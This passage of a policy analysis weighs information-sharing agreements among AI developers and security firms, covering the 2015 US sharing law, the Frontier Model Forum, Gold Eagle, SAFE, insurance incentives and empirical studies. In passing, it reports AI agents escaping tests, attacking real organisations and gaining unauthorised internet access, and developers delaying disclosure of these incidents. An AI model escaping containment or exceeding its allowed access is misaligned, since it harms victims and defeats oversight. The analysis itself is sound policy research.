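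This threat doesn't always work. In October 2026 details of a flaw called php2shell appeared on a public forum a day early. The security company Akamai says that a researcher then published a reconstruction of it before a patch existed, and that attempts to exploit it began before most administrators knew they had something to fix. In 2018 news of Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws, got out six days before the planned date, but that embargo had lasted almost six months, so companies still had most of the time they expected.

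Recipients can also profit from early warnings without breaking the rules. According to Hackaday, a few companies had advance notice of the Heartbleed flaw in 2014 and advertised that they were already safe, while the makers of Linux systems were unprepared. An agreement could reduce this advantage by forbidding members to advertise their fixes until everyone has had time to repair the flaw.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

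The Act protects American companies from some of the legal risks of sharing information about cyber threats with one another and with the government, but it doesn't require anyone to share. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as signs of an attack or a description of a flaw, and "defensive measures" against them. The Act protects companies from lawsuits over the sharing if they follow its rules, which include removing irrelevant personal information. It also contains the antitrust exemption mentioned in the last section.

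CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* adds that the Act protects companies that monitor their systems for attacks in ways that might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules. This matters for information sharing because companies must be able to look for attacks without legal risk before they can share what they find.

The Act lowers the legal part of c, the cost of sharing. In the sharing game with s = 1 and c = 3, suppose legal risk accounts for 2.5 of the cost. With the Act's protection, c falls to 0.5 and sharing becomes the dominant strategy. If the Act lapses, c returns to 3 and the firms are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

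As of early December 2026 the Act is in force, but it will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it. The Act was originally due to expire in September 2025. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that it lapsed briefly during the government shutdown that autumn and again in early 2026. Since then Congress has extended it for short periods.

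A longer renewal has support from industry and both parties. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. Experts consulted by Congress's auditors also want a long renewal, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

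The obstacle is in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, insists on adding a provision about free speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). On 3 December the Senate majority leader took the first step towards a vote on a government funding bill that might also include the defence bill, but senators were still negotiating (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, 2026).

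The Act's sunset clause preserves protection for information that companies shared while the Act was in force. The short extensions do more to discourage future sharing, because a company has less reason to build a sharing programme if protection for newly shared information may end within weeks.

The Act also fits some kinds of AI information better than others. A jailbreak may count as a threat indicator because it defeats a security control, but a test result showing that a model can help make a biological weapon probably doesn't. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of specialists in both fields, found deep uncertainty about what counts as a vulnerability in an AI system. For example, someone wearing sunglasses may confuse a facial recognition system without meaning to attack it.

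### Three arrangements for AI

The table compares the Frontier Model Forum's agreement with two newer arrangements. Gold Eagle is a US government programme, and SAFE (the Shared AI Findings Exchange) is an industry proposal.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Gold Eagle | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | In use since March 2025 | In use since July 2026 | Draft from August 2026 |
| Who belongs | Six large developers | Government agencies, AI developers, software makers and essential services, with no public list | Not settled, but more than 120 technology organisations support it |
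| What it covers | Flaws in frontier models, threats to them and capabilities of concern | Flaws in software, especially those that AI finds | AI security incidents and near misses |
| Who receives the information | Members only | Participants, with the terms for everyone else unsettled | Affected organisations directly, and others through published lessons |
| What is compulsory | No sharing | No sharing and no repairs | Not settled |
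| Consequence of contributing nothing | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Main effect on payoffs | Lower leakage cost | Greater benefit to recipients | Lower leakage cost |

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

All of the Frontier Model Forum's member companies signed its information-sharing agreement. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent the previous year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections. It deliberately kept the scope narrow and focused on major risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyber attacks.

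Before the agreement, the Forum had experimented with sharing material that its members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on attackers, the Forum helped to notify researchers at the other companies. The companies gave up little by doing this, since their rivals could soon have read the same material, so it was an easier test than sharing information they would otherwise keep secret.

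The Frontier Model Forum reported in February 2026 that its members had shared information in all three of the agreement's categories, and that this had helped them improve the safety and security of their models. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings the members exchanged, how quickly they shared them, or whether one company supplied most of them. The Forum also depends on its members for support, so it has a reason to describe the agreement as a success.

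The agreement mainly lowers the leakage cost. Only six companies receive the information, through a confidential system that the Forum says protects their intellectual property and complies with antitrust law. The benefit to a recipient is also large, because the members build similar products.

The Forum has announced nothing that would increase the chance of detecting a member that withholds information. It has described no minimum contribution, no audit of what members hold back and no penalty for a member that receives information without sharing any.

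The Forum also plans to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told Congress in June that all six members were parties to the agreement, but mentioned no outside company that had joined. Outsiders would bring information that the members lack and would need many of the same warnings, but each new recipient could also leak information. The Forum could start by sharing one category with them, such as jailbreaks that also work on their models.

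Meserole, the Forum's executive director, also asked the government to explain what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and when information they volunteer to an agency could become public. His request suggests that the Forum's lawyers haven't removed all the legal risk. He advised Congress to build on existing channels rather than create new ones, because the participants already trust each other. This advice is reasonable, but he has an interest in it because he runs one of those channels.

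### Sharing against copying

In April 2026 the Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working together through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, the unauthorised copying of their models. Developers have unusually strong reasons to share information about this copying, because a customer might split a million suspicious questions among three of them so that none sees enough to be sure. By comparing accounts, the developers could recognise the pattern, which is the bonus for mutual sharing in the stag hunt.

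Each developer also loses business if a cheap copy of any leading model reaches the market, so s is high. Meserole adds that if the makers of a copy release it openly, attackers of all kinds can use its abilities.

Meserole said legal guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable". Antitrust law may be part of the reason, because competitors that agree to refuse the same customers might face accusations of a boycott. They can reduce this risk by exchanging only evidence and letting each company decide for itself whether to block an account.

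### Gold Eagle

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws "in voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, as Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) explains. Under the plan the law firm describes, AI companies, or others that use their models, would search software for flaws, software companies would write the fixes, and operators of essential services would install them.

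The government announced Gold Eagle on 14 July and said it had already begun to receive and prioritise flaws (White House, *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, 2026). The Treasury runs it with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security (The Record, *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). The group includes developers of open-source AI models, but the national cyber director didn't name any (The Straits Times, *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*). Anthropic was expected to take part (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

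A developer loses little by telling Gold Eagle about a flaw in someone else's software, because the flaw doesn't reflect badly on the developer's own product. If the information leaks, most of the harm falls on the organisations that use the software and on its maker, whose customers may lose confidence in it. Developers will therefore probably contribute more readily to Gold Eagle than to an exchange about their own mistakes.

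Coordination can also save work. If three developers each search the same 90 programs for flaws, they perform 270 searches and may report the same flaw to a program's maker three times. Dividing the list would cut this to 90 searches. But different models may find different flaws, so it is probably worth searching the most important programs more than once.

Repairing flaws may be a bigger problem than finding them. *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes several security specialists who say that organisations already know of more flaws than they can repair. One of them, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, points out that the government's list of flaws attackers are already using has more than 1,600 entries, and that federal agencies are missing the deadlines to fix them. Gold Eagle can tell an organisation what to repair first, but it can't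 supply the engineers and doesn't order anyone to make repairs. The experts in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) likewise thought that the government had promised too much, but that help with priorities could be useful.

The announcement left many rules unsettled. Mayer Brown notes that the government hadn't explained how long only participants would know about a flaw, or whether a software company could warn its own customers in the meantime. The same questions divided NGSS and CERT in 2003. Participants could avoid a similar dispute by agreeing on the answers before they share anything. According to Muncaster, Gold Eagle is believed to use a reporting system that the government developed with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which also houses CERT.

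Gold Eagle also needs the 2015 Act. In a letter to House leaders quoted by Federal News Network, industry associations wrote that the programme would be "fundamentally at risk" if Congress let the Act expire. The associations were lobbying for an extension, but they said the administration itself had described the programme as dependent on the Act.

In July 2025 the government's AI Action Plan called for an ISAC devoted to AI security, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Gold Eagle fills only part of that role because it focuses on software flaws. A hospital that discovers a new way to manipulate its chatbot would still need somewhere else to report it.

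### SAFE

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that the chipmaker Nvidia formed, proposed SAFE on 4 August 2026, soon after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had attacked real organisations. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the draft, under which organisations would report incidents and near misses in confidence and promptly notify anyone affected. They would then study the causes together, and SAFE would publish tests, detection rules and other guidance for everyone to use.

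AI failures often need this kind of analysis because a simple patch may not exist. Musser and colleagues explain that repairing a flaw in a model can require expensive retraining, may make the model worse at other tasks and is sometimes impossible. A flaw can also depend on the data a company used to train its version. A warning that contains only an instruction to install an update is therefore less useful than an account of what went wrong and how to recognise it.

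Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tries to cross a boundary and fails never makes the news. OpenAI could have used an information-sharing exchange to report its agent's unauthorised internet access in May 2026.

SAFE would keep reports confidential to reduce the harm companies face from leaks. The draft also says that no single vendor should control the group's findings, which matters because Nvidia sells chips to many of the companies that might report. But SAFE would leave existing legal duties in place, and a private body can't promise immunity from lawsuits or prosecution. The confidential reports might become evidence in a trial. American aviation's reporting programme solved a similar problem because the FAA agreed to waive its own penalties. SAFE would need help from governments to offer the same protection.

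An organisation could also read SAFE's public guidance without ever reporting anything. Public guidance would benefit society more than a members-only agreement, but it would also increase the temptation to free ride. SAFE could reserve some details for organisations that contribute, as long as everyone can receive warnings about urgent dangers without paying or contributing.

### Insurance for firms that share

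Liu and colleagues propose that an ISAC reward members that share information by insuring them against attacks. In their mathematical model, the right policy leads members to share as much as is best for the whole group.

A simple example, not from the paper, shows how this could solve the prisoner's dilemma. In the sharing game with b = 5, s = 1 and c = 3, suppose each of the two firms has a 10% chance of a costly breach and pays 3 into a fund as a condition of membership. The fund pays 30 to a firm that suffers a breach, but only if that firm has shared its information. The insurance is therefore worth 3 on average to a firm that shares and nothing to a firm that withholds.

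| Payoff to a firm when | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| both share | 3 | 3 |
| it shares alone | −2 | −2 |
| only the other shares | 5 | 2 |
| neither shares | 0 | −3 |

With insurance, a firm's payoff is 1 higher if it shares than if it doesn't, whatever the other firm does, so sharing is the dominant strategy. When both firms share, the scheme costs them nothing on average, because they get back what they pay in.

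Liu and colleagues add payments between members so that every firm gains by joining. Such payments could help the large developer and small deployer from the earlier example, where s was 4 for the developer and 1 for the deployer. If only the developer shares, it gets 1 and the deployer gets 5. If both share, the developer gets 6 but the deployer gets only 3, so the deployer would refuse. If both share and the developer pays the deployer 3, the developer gets 3 and the deployer gets 6, which is better for both than when only the developer shares.

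It is hard to prove that a firm has shared its information. Liu and colleagues assume that everyone can see how much of its information each member contributes. In reality, a firm could report half of what it knows and say that this was everything. Suppose the insurer discovers this with probability q when the firm makes an insurance claim. In the example, a firm that withholds then loses 3q in expected insurance but still saves 2, so it shares only if q is above two thirds.

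An insurer may be better placed than rivals to detect that a firm has withheld information, though. The Congressional Research Service expects a cyber insurer to conduct or monitor an independent investigation after a claim. The investigators might find that the firm had known about the flaw for months and told nobody. But they would examine only firms that made claims, so a firm that was never attacked could withhold information without being caught.

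Doubling both the payment and the cover would reduce the necessary q to one third. But a firm that expects the insurer to pay for most of its losses has less reason to prevent them. Insurers also have trouble when many members have the same flaw, because one attack could produce claims from all of them at once. Frontier developers might be particularly hard to insure because their models often share weaknesses. If a developer's agent breaks into someone else's computers, much of the loss falls on the victim, so the scheme would have to cover the developer's liability as well as its own losses.

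### Outside attackers and a firm's own failures

A company looks vigilant when it warns its rivals about a foreign hacker. If it reports its own mistake, it looks careless and may give evidence to people who want to sue it. In the sharing game with b = 5 and s = 1, sharing is the dominant strategy when a warning about an attacker costs 0.5, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma when a report of the firm's own failure costs 4. The same two companies could therefore cooperate well against attackers and still hide their failures from each other.

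The rules also suit information about attackers better than information about incidents that members cause. The Forum's threats category covers attempts to access or manipulate models, but none of its three categories is specifically for incidents that a member causes. A developer whose agent escaped from a test could report the escape as a capability of concern, since the Forum lists model autonomy as an example. But the developer would have to decide that the escape revealed a dangerous capability, not just a badly designed test.

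The record from 2026 partly supports the distinction. The developers were cooperating against copying by April, but CNA reports that AI companies often disclosed their own agents' escapes weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers found them. Hugging Face, which was attacked in one of these escapes, told the public within three days of the attack's end.

But some of the delay came from ignorance, as it did at Anthropic. Google's seven weeks of public silence after it apparently knew are stronger evidence of reluctance. The public record also doesn't include what the companies told one another privately, so it may exaggerate the difference.

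Earlier breaches of ordinary companies suggest that being attacked isn't enough to make a firm disclose what happened. When the Congressional Research Service reviewed recent breaches in 2015, it found that most of the details came from outside experts, not the firms involved. These firms were victims of crime, but the breaches also showed that their defences had failed. They may have overestimated how much disclosure would hurt them. The retailer Target's share price rose 19% in the three months after news of its breach in 2013, more than those of three competitors, though one company over three months is weak evidence.

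Developers also share some of their own weaknesses. Anthropic published jailbreaks that affected its models, and the Forum's members have exchanged collections of them. Every developer expects to have jailbreaks and can often block one before telling anyone. Evidence that a company has harmed somebody or broken a safety promise seems harder to share. In November 2026 President Trump's AI task force discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents, along with ways for essential services to report attacks and flaws without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA. The Forum could act sooner by adding members' own test failures as a fourth category and setting a deadline for sharing them.

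## Whether information-sharing agreements work: the evidence

An information-sharing agreement prevents harm only if members share what they know, recipients act on it, and their actions stop an attack or failure. Most studies measure just one of these steps. Counts of shared warnings and repairs, for example, don't show whether anybody read the warnings or how much damage the repairs prevented.

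The studies with the clearest results are about websites, phishing and hospitals, so they are only indirect evidence about agreements between AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum reports favourably on its own agreement but gives no figures.

### Whether members share

The US government has run a free, voluntary sharing system, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), since 2016. It passes defensive measures and signs of attacks between computers in real time, and companies, federal agencies, ISACs and foreign governments can join. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs the system. The figures in the table come from the DHS inspector general's report *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

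| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

An earlier audit, from September 2024, examined the decline up to 2022. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, the auditors partly blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep organisations that supply data. CISA also stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explanation, but participation had already halved by 2021, so this can't explain most of the loss. The auditors attributed the fall in indicators largely to one federal agency, which stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns about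 transferring its data.

The recovery in 2024 also depended on a single contributor. A private cybersecurity platform joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million indicators. The platform's share comes to about 4.4 million indicators in each collection, which suggests that the total counts many of them twice.

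AIS has almost no defence against free riding. Participants don't have to contribute anything, and CISA removes the names of those that do, so nobody can single out a free rider and stop sharing with it. But free riding doesn't explain why so many organisations left, because a free rider has no reason to give up a free service. They may have left because the information wasn't useful enough to justify the effort of receiving it. CISA officials told the auditors that recipients had trouble picking out the indicators relevant to their own sector. An earlier audit, DHS OIG (2022), also found limited progress on the quality of the information in 2019 and 2020, when participation was still growing.

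The value of the information to its recipient (b in the sharing game) may therefore have been too low. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected contributors from some legal risks throughout these years, but reducing those risks wasn't enough to keep them.

The auditors surveyed 135 participants, but only ten replied, none of them federal agencies. These ten considered AIS useful, but organisations that like a service may be more willing to answer questions about it. The audits also have no comparison group and don't measure how many attacks AIS stopped. CISA estimated that AIS cost $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants.

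Naugle, Silva and Aamir, in *Cooperation and Free Riding in Cyber Security Information-Sharing Programs*, simulated a sharing programme at Sandia National Laboratories, modelling the decisions of managers and security staff in each organisation. Free riding made sharing more volatile and less beneficial at first, but cost savings and the perceived usefulness of the information were likely to make the programme succeed later. A programme can therefore survive a poor start if its members behave as the model assumes. AIS, by contrast, grew for four years and then lost half its participants in a single year.

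Laboratory experiments offer some support for penalties. In a 2000 experiment, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens to keep or put into a common pool. Each token in the pool paid 0.4 to every member, so its contributor lost 0.6 while the group as a whole gained 0.6. When members could not penalize free riders, contributions declined over the rounds. When they could pay to reduce one another's earnings, contributions rose, and groups that kept the same members throughout contributed nearly all their tokens.

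Unlike companies that share warnings, these players could see exactly how much each of the others had kept. The experiment therefore supports penalties more strongly where an auditor can check companies' contributions than in a system like AIS.

### Whether recipients act

Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, tested whether warnings lead recipients to act. Over two months in 2011, they took public reports of websites spreading malicious software and sent notices about some of the sites to people who could clean them up, such as site owners and hosting companies. Within a day, 32% of the sites with a detailed notice were clean, compared with 13% of those with no notice. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%.

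Notices with only a minimal description of the problem worked about as well as no notice. A second notice from a different source didn't help. The study measured how quickly sites became clean, but not how many visitors this saved from infection.

A larger study, *Remedying Web Hijacking*, examined 760,935 hijacking cases that Google detected between July 2014 and June 2015. Direct contact with the site's owner raised the likelihood of a clean-up by more than 50% and shortened infections by at least 62%. The study was observational, and owners whom Google could contact directly may have looked after their sites better than others. More than 12% of the sites were attacked again within 30 days, often because the owner had removed the visible damage without repairing the underlying weakness.

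*I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam* (Hennig, Veit and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on 581 German websites. Attackers had altered the sites to redirect some search-engine visitors to fraudulent shops, while the owners saw nothing unusual. Some owners received a warning from a university, a hosting provider or the German government's computer emergency team, in one of three wordings, and the rest received none. Owners who were warned were significantly more likely to repair their sites, but neither the sender nor the wording made a significant difference.

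Even so, 58% of the warned owners didn't repair their sites. The researchers interviewed 42 of them, and many had overlooked the messages or dismissed them as spam.

Hennig and colleagues also review earlier experiments. The table combines some of those results with their own and with Vasek and Moore's. The experiments ran for different lengths of time, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

| Problem | Share of warned sites repaired |
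|---|---|
| Malicious software | 62% after 16 days, compared with 45% without a notice |
| Hidden redirects to fraudulent shops | 42% |
| The Heartbleed flaw | About 57% |
| A missing privacy setting | 34% to 76%, depending on the sender, wording and use of email or post |
| Publicly readable code repositories | 24% |
| Certificates that browsers would soon distrust | 90% after 40 days, with or without a notice |

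The certificate problem was so well known that individual warnings made no measurable difference. For the privacy setting, owners complied more often when the message mentioned fines and came from a university's law group, which suggests that recipients respond to incentives as well as information.

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, estimate that once an unfixed flaw became public, the software company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. This estimate could be biased because security researchers don't choose at random which flaws to publish. For example, they may publish sooner when a company is ignoring them. The study measured when companies released fixes, not when users installed them, which may be much later.

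This result supports publication deadlines more than it supports confidential exchanges. If a member of a private forum ignores a warning, its customers never find out, so it faces no public pressure to act. The forum could create some of that pressure by agreeing on a date to publish the warning.

### Whether harm falls

The most direct evidence that withholding information does harm comes from phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal bank customers' passwords. Banks hire specialist companies to get these sites removed. Each company compiles its own list of fake sites, including sites that imitate banks it doesn't work for. *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) uses six months of lists from two such companies, which weren't sharing them with each other.

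According to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, in more than a third of cases the company responsible for removing a fake bank page didn't know that it existed, although its competitor did. *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, the researchers' summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that a phishing site lasted about five days longer if the responsible company never learned of it, and two days longer on average if it learned late.

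Clayton (2008), in *Co-operating to tackle “phishing”?*, estimates how much money the longer lifetimes put at risk over six months.

| | Company A's banks | Company B's banks |
|---|---|---|
| Money at risk without sharing | $276 million | $32 million |
| Expected with sharing | $113 million | $28.5 million |
| Reduction | $163 million | $3.5 million |

These are estimates of exposure, and the researchers call the underlying model "rough and ready". The estimates assume that the companies would have removed the missed sites as quickly as the others if they had known about them. But missed sites may be harder to remove, or may attract fewer victims. A few very long-lived sites also raise the average. On free web hosts, sites that the imitated organisation didn't know about lasted 115 hours on average, but half were gone within 29 hours. Moore, Clayton and Stern later examined how much these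 long-lived sites matter in *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites*.

The table also shows why the companies might refuse to share. Company B's banks would gain little from A's list, and B would lose an advantage over a competitor. Most of the gain would go to A's banks and their customers. B could therefore be worse off if both companies share than if both withhold, in which case the two are not in a prisoner's dilemma.

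An executive at Cyveillance, another take-down company, objected that forced sharing would drive the best companies out of the business, since they would have to give away data that was expensive to collect. Moore replied in Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* by proposing a club whose members pay for what they receive. If company A found 200 sites imitating B's client that B had missed, and B found 100 for A, B would pay A a fee for the difference of 100 sites.

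A member could try to avoid the fee by claiming to have already found a site itself. Moore suggests adding a few false addresses to the shared list to expose any member that falsely claims to have found one independently. Harvard Magazine reports that he tried without success to persuade the companies to share. The study therefore shows the harm that withholding probably caused, but doesn't test an agreement in operation.

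### The hospital study

*Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?* (Zhang, Pang and Wattal, 2019) studied hospitals that joined a health information exchange, which lets hospitals and other providers send one another patients' records electronically under common rules. Members don't exchange warnings about attackers, so the study doesn't test an ISAC. Joining could make a hospital's data less secure, because the shared records might attract intruders and each member might rely on the others to pay for security. But an exchange can also require its members to follow secure procedures.

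A study of more than 3,000 American hospitals from 2010 to 2015 found that joining an information exchange reduced the likelihood of a breach by 35%, according to a summary from the Fox School of Business. The reduction was larger in states with security laws for exchanges. Hospitals also adopted more security software after joining.

The researchers compared the change in breaches at hospitals that joined the exchange with the change at hospitals that didn't, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between the two groups, such as a richer hospital's better equipment, but not the effect of other things that changed when a hospital joined. For example, a new head of technology might have joined the exchange and bought security software in the same year. The researchers also matched similar hospitals and used instrumental variables, which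 are factors that affect whether a hospital joins but are assumed not to affect breaches in any other way. These methods make the result more credible, but the instruments can mislead if that assumption is wrong.

Another version of *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?* gives the reduction as 1.7 percentage points, or 43%, which implies a fall from about 4% to 2.3%. Breaches by insiders and through illegal access to computer systems became less likely, but breaches by outsiders did not change significantly. Shared rules on who may open a patient's record could produce this pattern, whereas shared warnings about hackers would probably reduce attacks from outside.

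Choi, Chen and Tan (2023) reached a less favourable result in *Assessing the impact of health information exchange on hospital data breach risk*. IT-related breaches were 0.672 percentage points more likely after three years at hospitals that took part in an exchange. The increase was associated with exchanging data with outside providers, with no significant increase for exchanges with inside providers. The two studies measure different kinds of participation and breach, so both could be right. A hospital's own staff might become more careful after it joins an exchange, while its new connections expose it to partners with weaker security.

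### Breach laws and the 2015 Act

Breach-notification laws require organisations to tell people when their personal data has been exposed. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) measured the laws' effect by using differences in when American states adopted them. With data from 2002 to 2009, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6%. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, had found no statistically significant effect.

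The data came from consumer complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. People who receive a breach notice may watch their accounts more closely and complain more often, so the true reduction could be larger than 6%. The laws could have worked by helping people protect themselves or by making companies more careful. The study can't easily separate these effects, and only self-protection depends on recipients using the information.

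In *The impact of information sharing legislation on cybersecurity industry*, Yang, Kwon and Lee (2020) compared American cybersecurity companies with companies in other industries before and after the 2015 Act. After the Act, the security companies' market value rose relative to the cost of replacing their assets (a ratio known as Tobin's Q). Sales also grew faster among large security companies.

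Yang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that firms invested more in security. If so, the result fits Gal-Or and Ghose's model, in which sharing encourages investment, better than Gordon and colleagues' model, in which sharing replaces it. But market evidence doesn't show whether breaches became rarer. Investors may also have expected more demand for security products for other reasons, such as a growing number of attacks. AIS is unlikely to have changed spending across the economy by itself, since it never had more than 304 participants at the end of any year in the audit, though the Act also protects sharing outside AIS.

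### Selection, detection and reporting

A simple comparison of members and non-members could make an agreement look better or worse than it is. Firms with good security teams may be more likely to join because they can use the warnings, and members would then suffer fewer breaches even if the agreement achieved nothing. But firms may also join because they have just been attacked or are attractive targets, which would make membership look harmful.

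*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, shows how large this second bias can be. It analyses a government survey of Israeli businesses, using the 993 firms that knew about official security instructions published in 2017. Firms with more precautions, such as passwords and software updates, reported more attacks, probably because many had added precautions after an attack.

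To deal with this, Gandal and colleagues used whether a firm had fully implemented the instructions to predict how many precautions it had in place before the attacks. More precautions were then associated with fewer incidents instead of more. For the firms at greatest risk, adopting all six basic precautions reduced the probability of an incident from 80% to 42%. The estimate could still be too favourable if firms that follow official instructions are also careful in ways the survey didn't measure. The survey counted attempted attacks that a firm had to deal with as well as successful ones.

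Better sharing can also increase the number of break-ins that firms detect. Suppose a group of firms suffers 100 break-ins a year and detects 40 of them. After the firms start sharing information, break-ins fall to 80, but shared warnings help the firms detect 70% of these, or 56. Detected break-ins have risen by 40% even though total break-ins have fallen by 20%.

Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to find its own three test incidents. Counting incidents by the date of discovery would have shown a sudden increase just after useful information became public. Counting them by the date they occurred avoids this mistake only if the company searches old and new records equally thoroughly.

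Even after firms notice an incident, they may not report it. An agreement that promises confidentiality could increase reports to other members while reducing public ones, so a researcher who relied on news stories would conclude that safety had improved. A new legal duty to report could increase public reports and make safety appear to have worsened.

These biases don't affect every study equally. Random assignment protects Hennig and colleagues' experiment against bias from differences between owners who receive warnings and those who don't, and the researchers could check the websites themselves. In the hospital study, better security software might help members detect more breaches, which would make the estimated reduction too small unless hospitals became less willing to report breaches after they joined.

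### What transfers to AI

The finding that recipients need details probably applies to AI developers too. A developer that receives a working jailbreak can try it on its own model, but can do little if told only that a new jailbreak exists. More detail also makes a leak more harmful, so the studies of notices support sending full instructions to a few recipients who can use them, rather than vague warnings to everyone.

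Frontier developers are less likely than the owners of small websites to mistake a warning for spam, because they have security teams and a channel they agreed on beforehand. Deployers and government agencies may be more like the website owners, as the slow response to OpenAI's email about the Medicare website suggests. A contact list that members test every few months would address this problem with little effort.

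Warnings may also need to work faster than they did in the experiments. A day after Vasek and Moore sent a detailed notice, 68% of the sites were still infected, whereas the credential theft that Google described in 2026 took less than six hours.

The phishing results are harder to apply to AI because removing a fake website ends the attack from that site. Musser and colleagues explain that a flaw in an AI model may have no patch. An attacker may also be able to reword a jailbreak after the developer blocks it. Suppose a warning leads an extra 17 out of 100 recipients to act, as in the malware experiment after 16 days. If only half of their measures work, the warning protects 8 or 9 recipients, and fewer if attackers adapt.

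A warning can still be worth sending when no repair exists. A deployer might disconnect a chatbot from its customer records, or a developer might suspend a dangerous test. These measures disrupt the recipient's own work in a way that deleting a fake bank page doesn't, so recipients may act less often, especially if they can't tell how likely an attack is. Warnings about near misses are particularly hard to act on because the recipient has to accept definite disruption to prevent something that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

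The hospital study is stronger evidence for common security rules than for exchanging warnings. AI developers could therefore require companies to pass a security check before joining an information exchange. Choi and colleagues' result is a reason to introduce the check before the Frontier Model Forum admits more companies, since a thief could steal a shared collection of jailbreaks from the member with the weakest security.

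The number of items shared is a poor measure of success, as AIS shows, because one contributor can multiply the total without making the information more useful. The Forum could record how many shared jailbreaks worked on each recipient's model, how long the recipient took to block them, and whether simple variations still worked a month later. An outside evaluator could publish the averages without revealing any jailbreak. The same records would show which members had supplied useful jailbreaks, as Moore's proposed club would do for phishing sites.

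The Forum could also test whether sharing warnings speeds up repairs. For minor flaws, it could choose at random which members received a warning immediately and which received it a week later, then compare how many in each group had blocked the attack by the end of that week. Delaying a warning about a severe flaw would be too dangerous. With only six members, the Forum would need to repeat the test with many flaws, and it would have to keep members from passing warnings to those still waiting.

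It will be much harder to measure whether an agreement prevents disasters. Suppose six developers together average three serious incidents a year, and the incidents occur independently. Even if an agreement had no effect, there would be about a 20% chance of one incident or none in its first year. If it halved the rate, there would still be about a 44% chance of two or more. Distinguishing an agreement that halved the rate from one that had no effect might take several years of data, and the models would have changed greatly by then.
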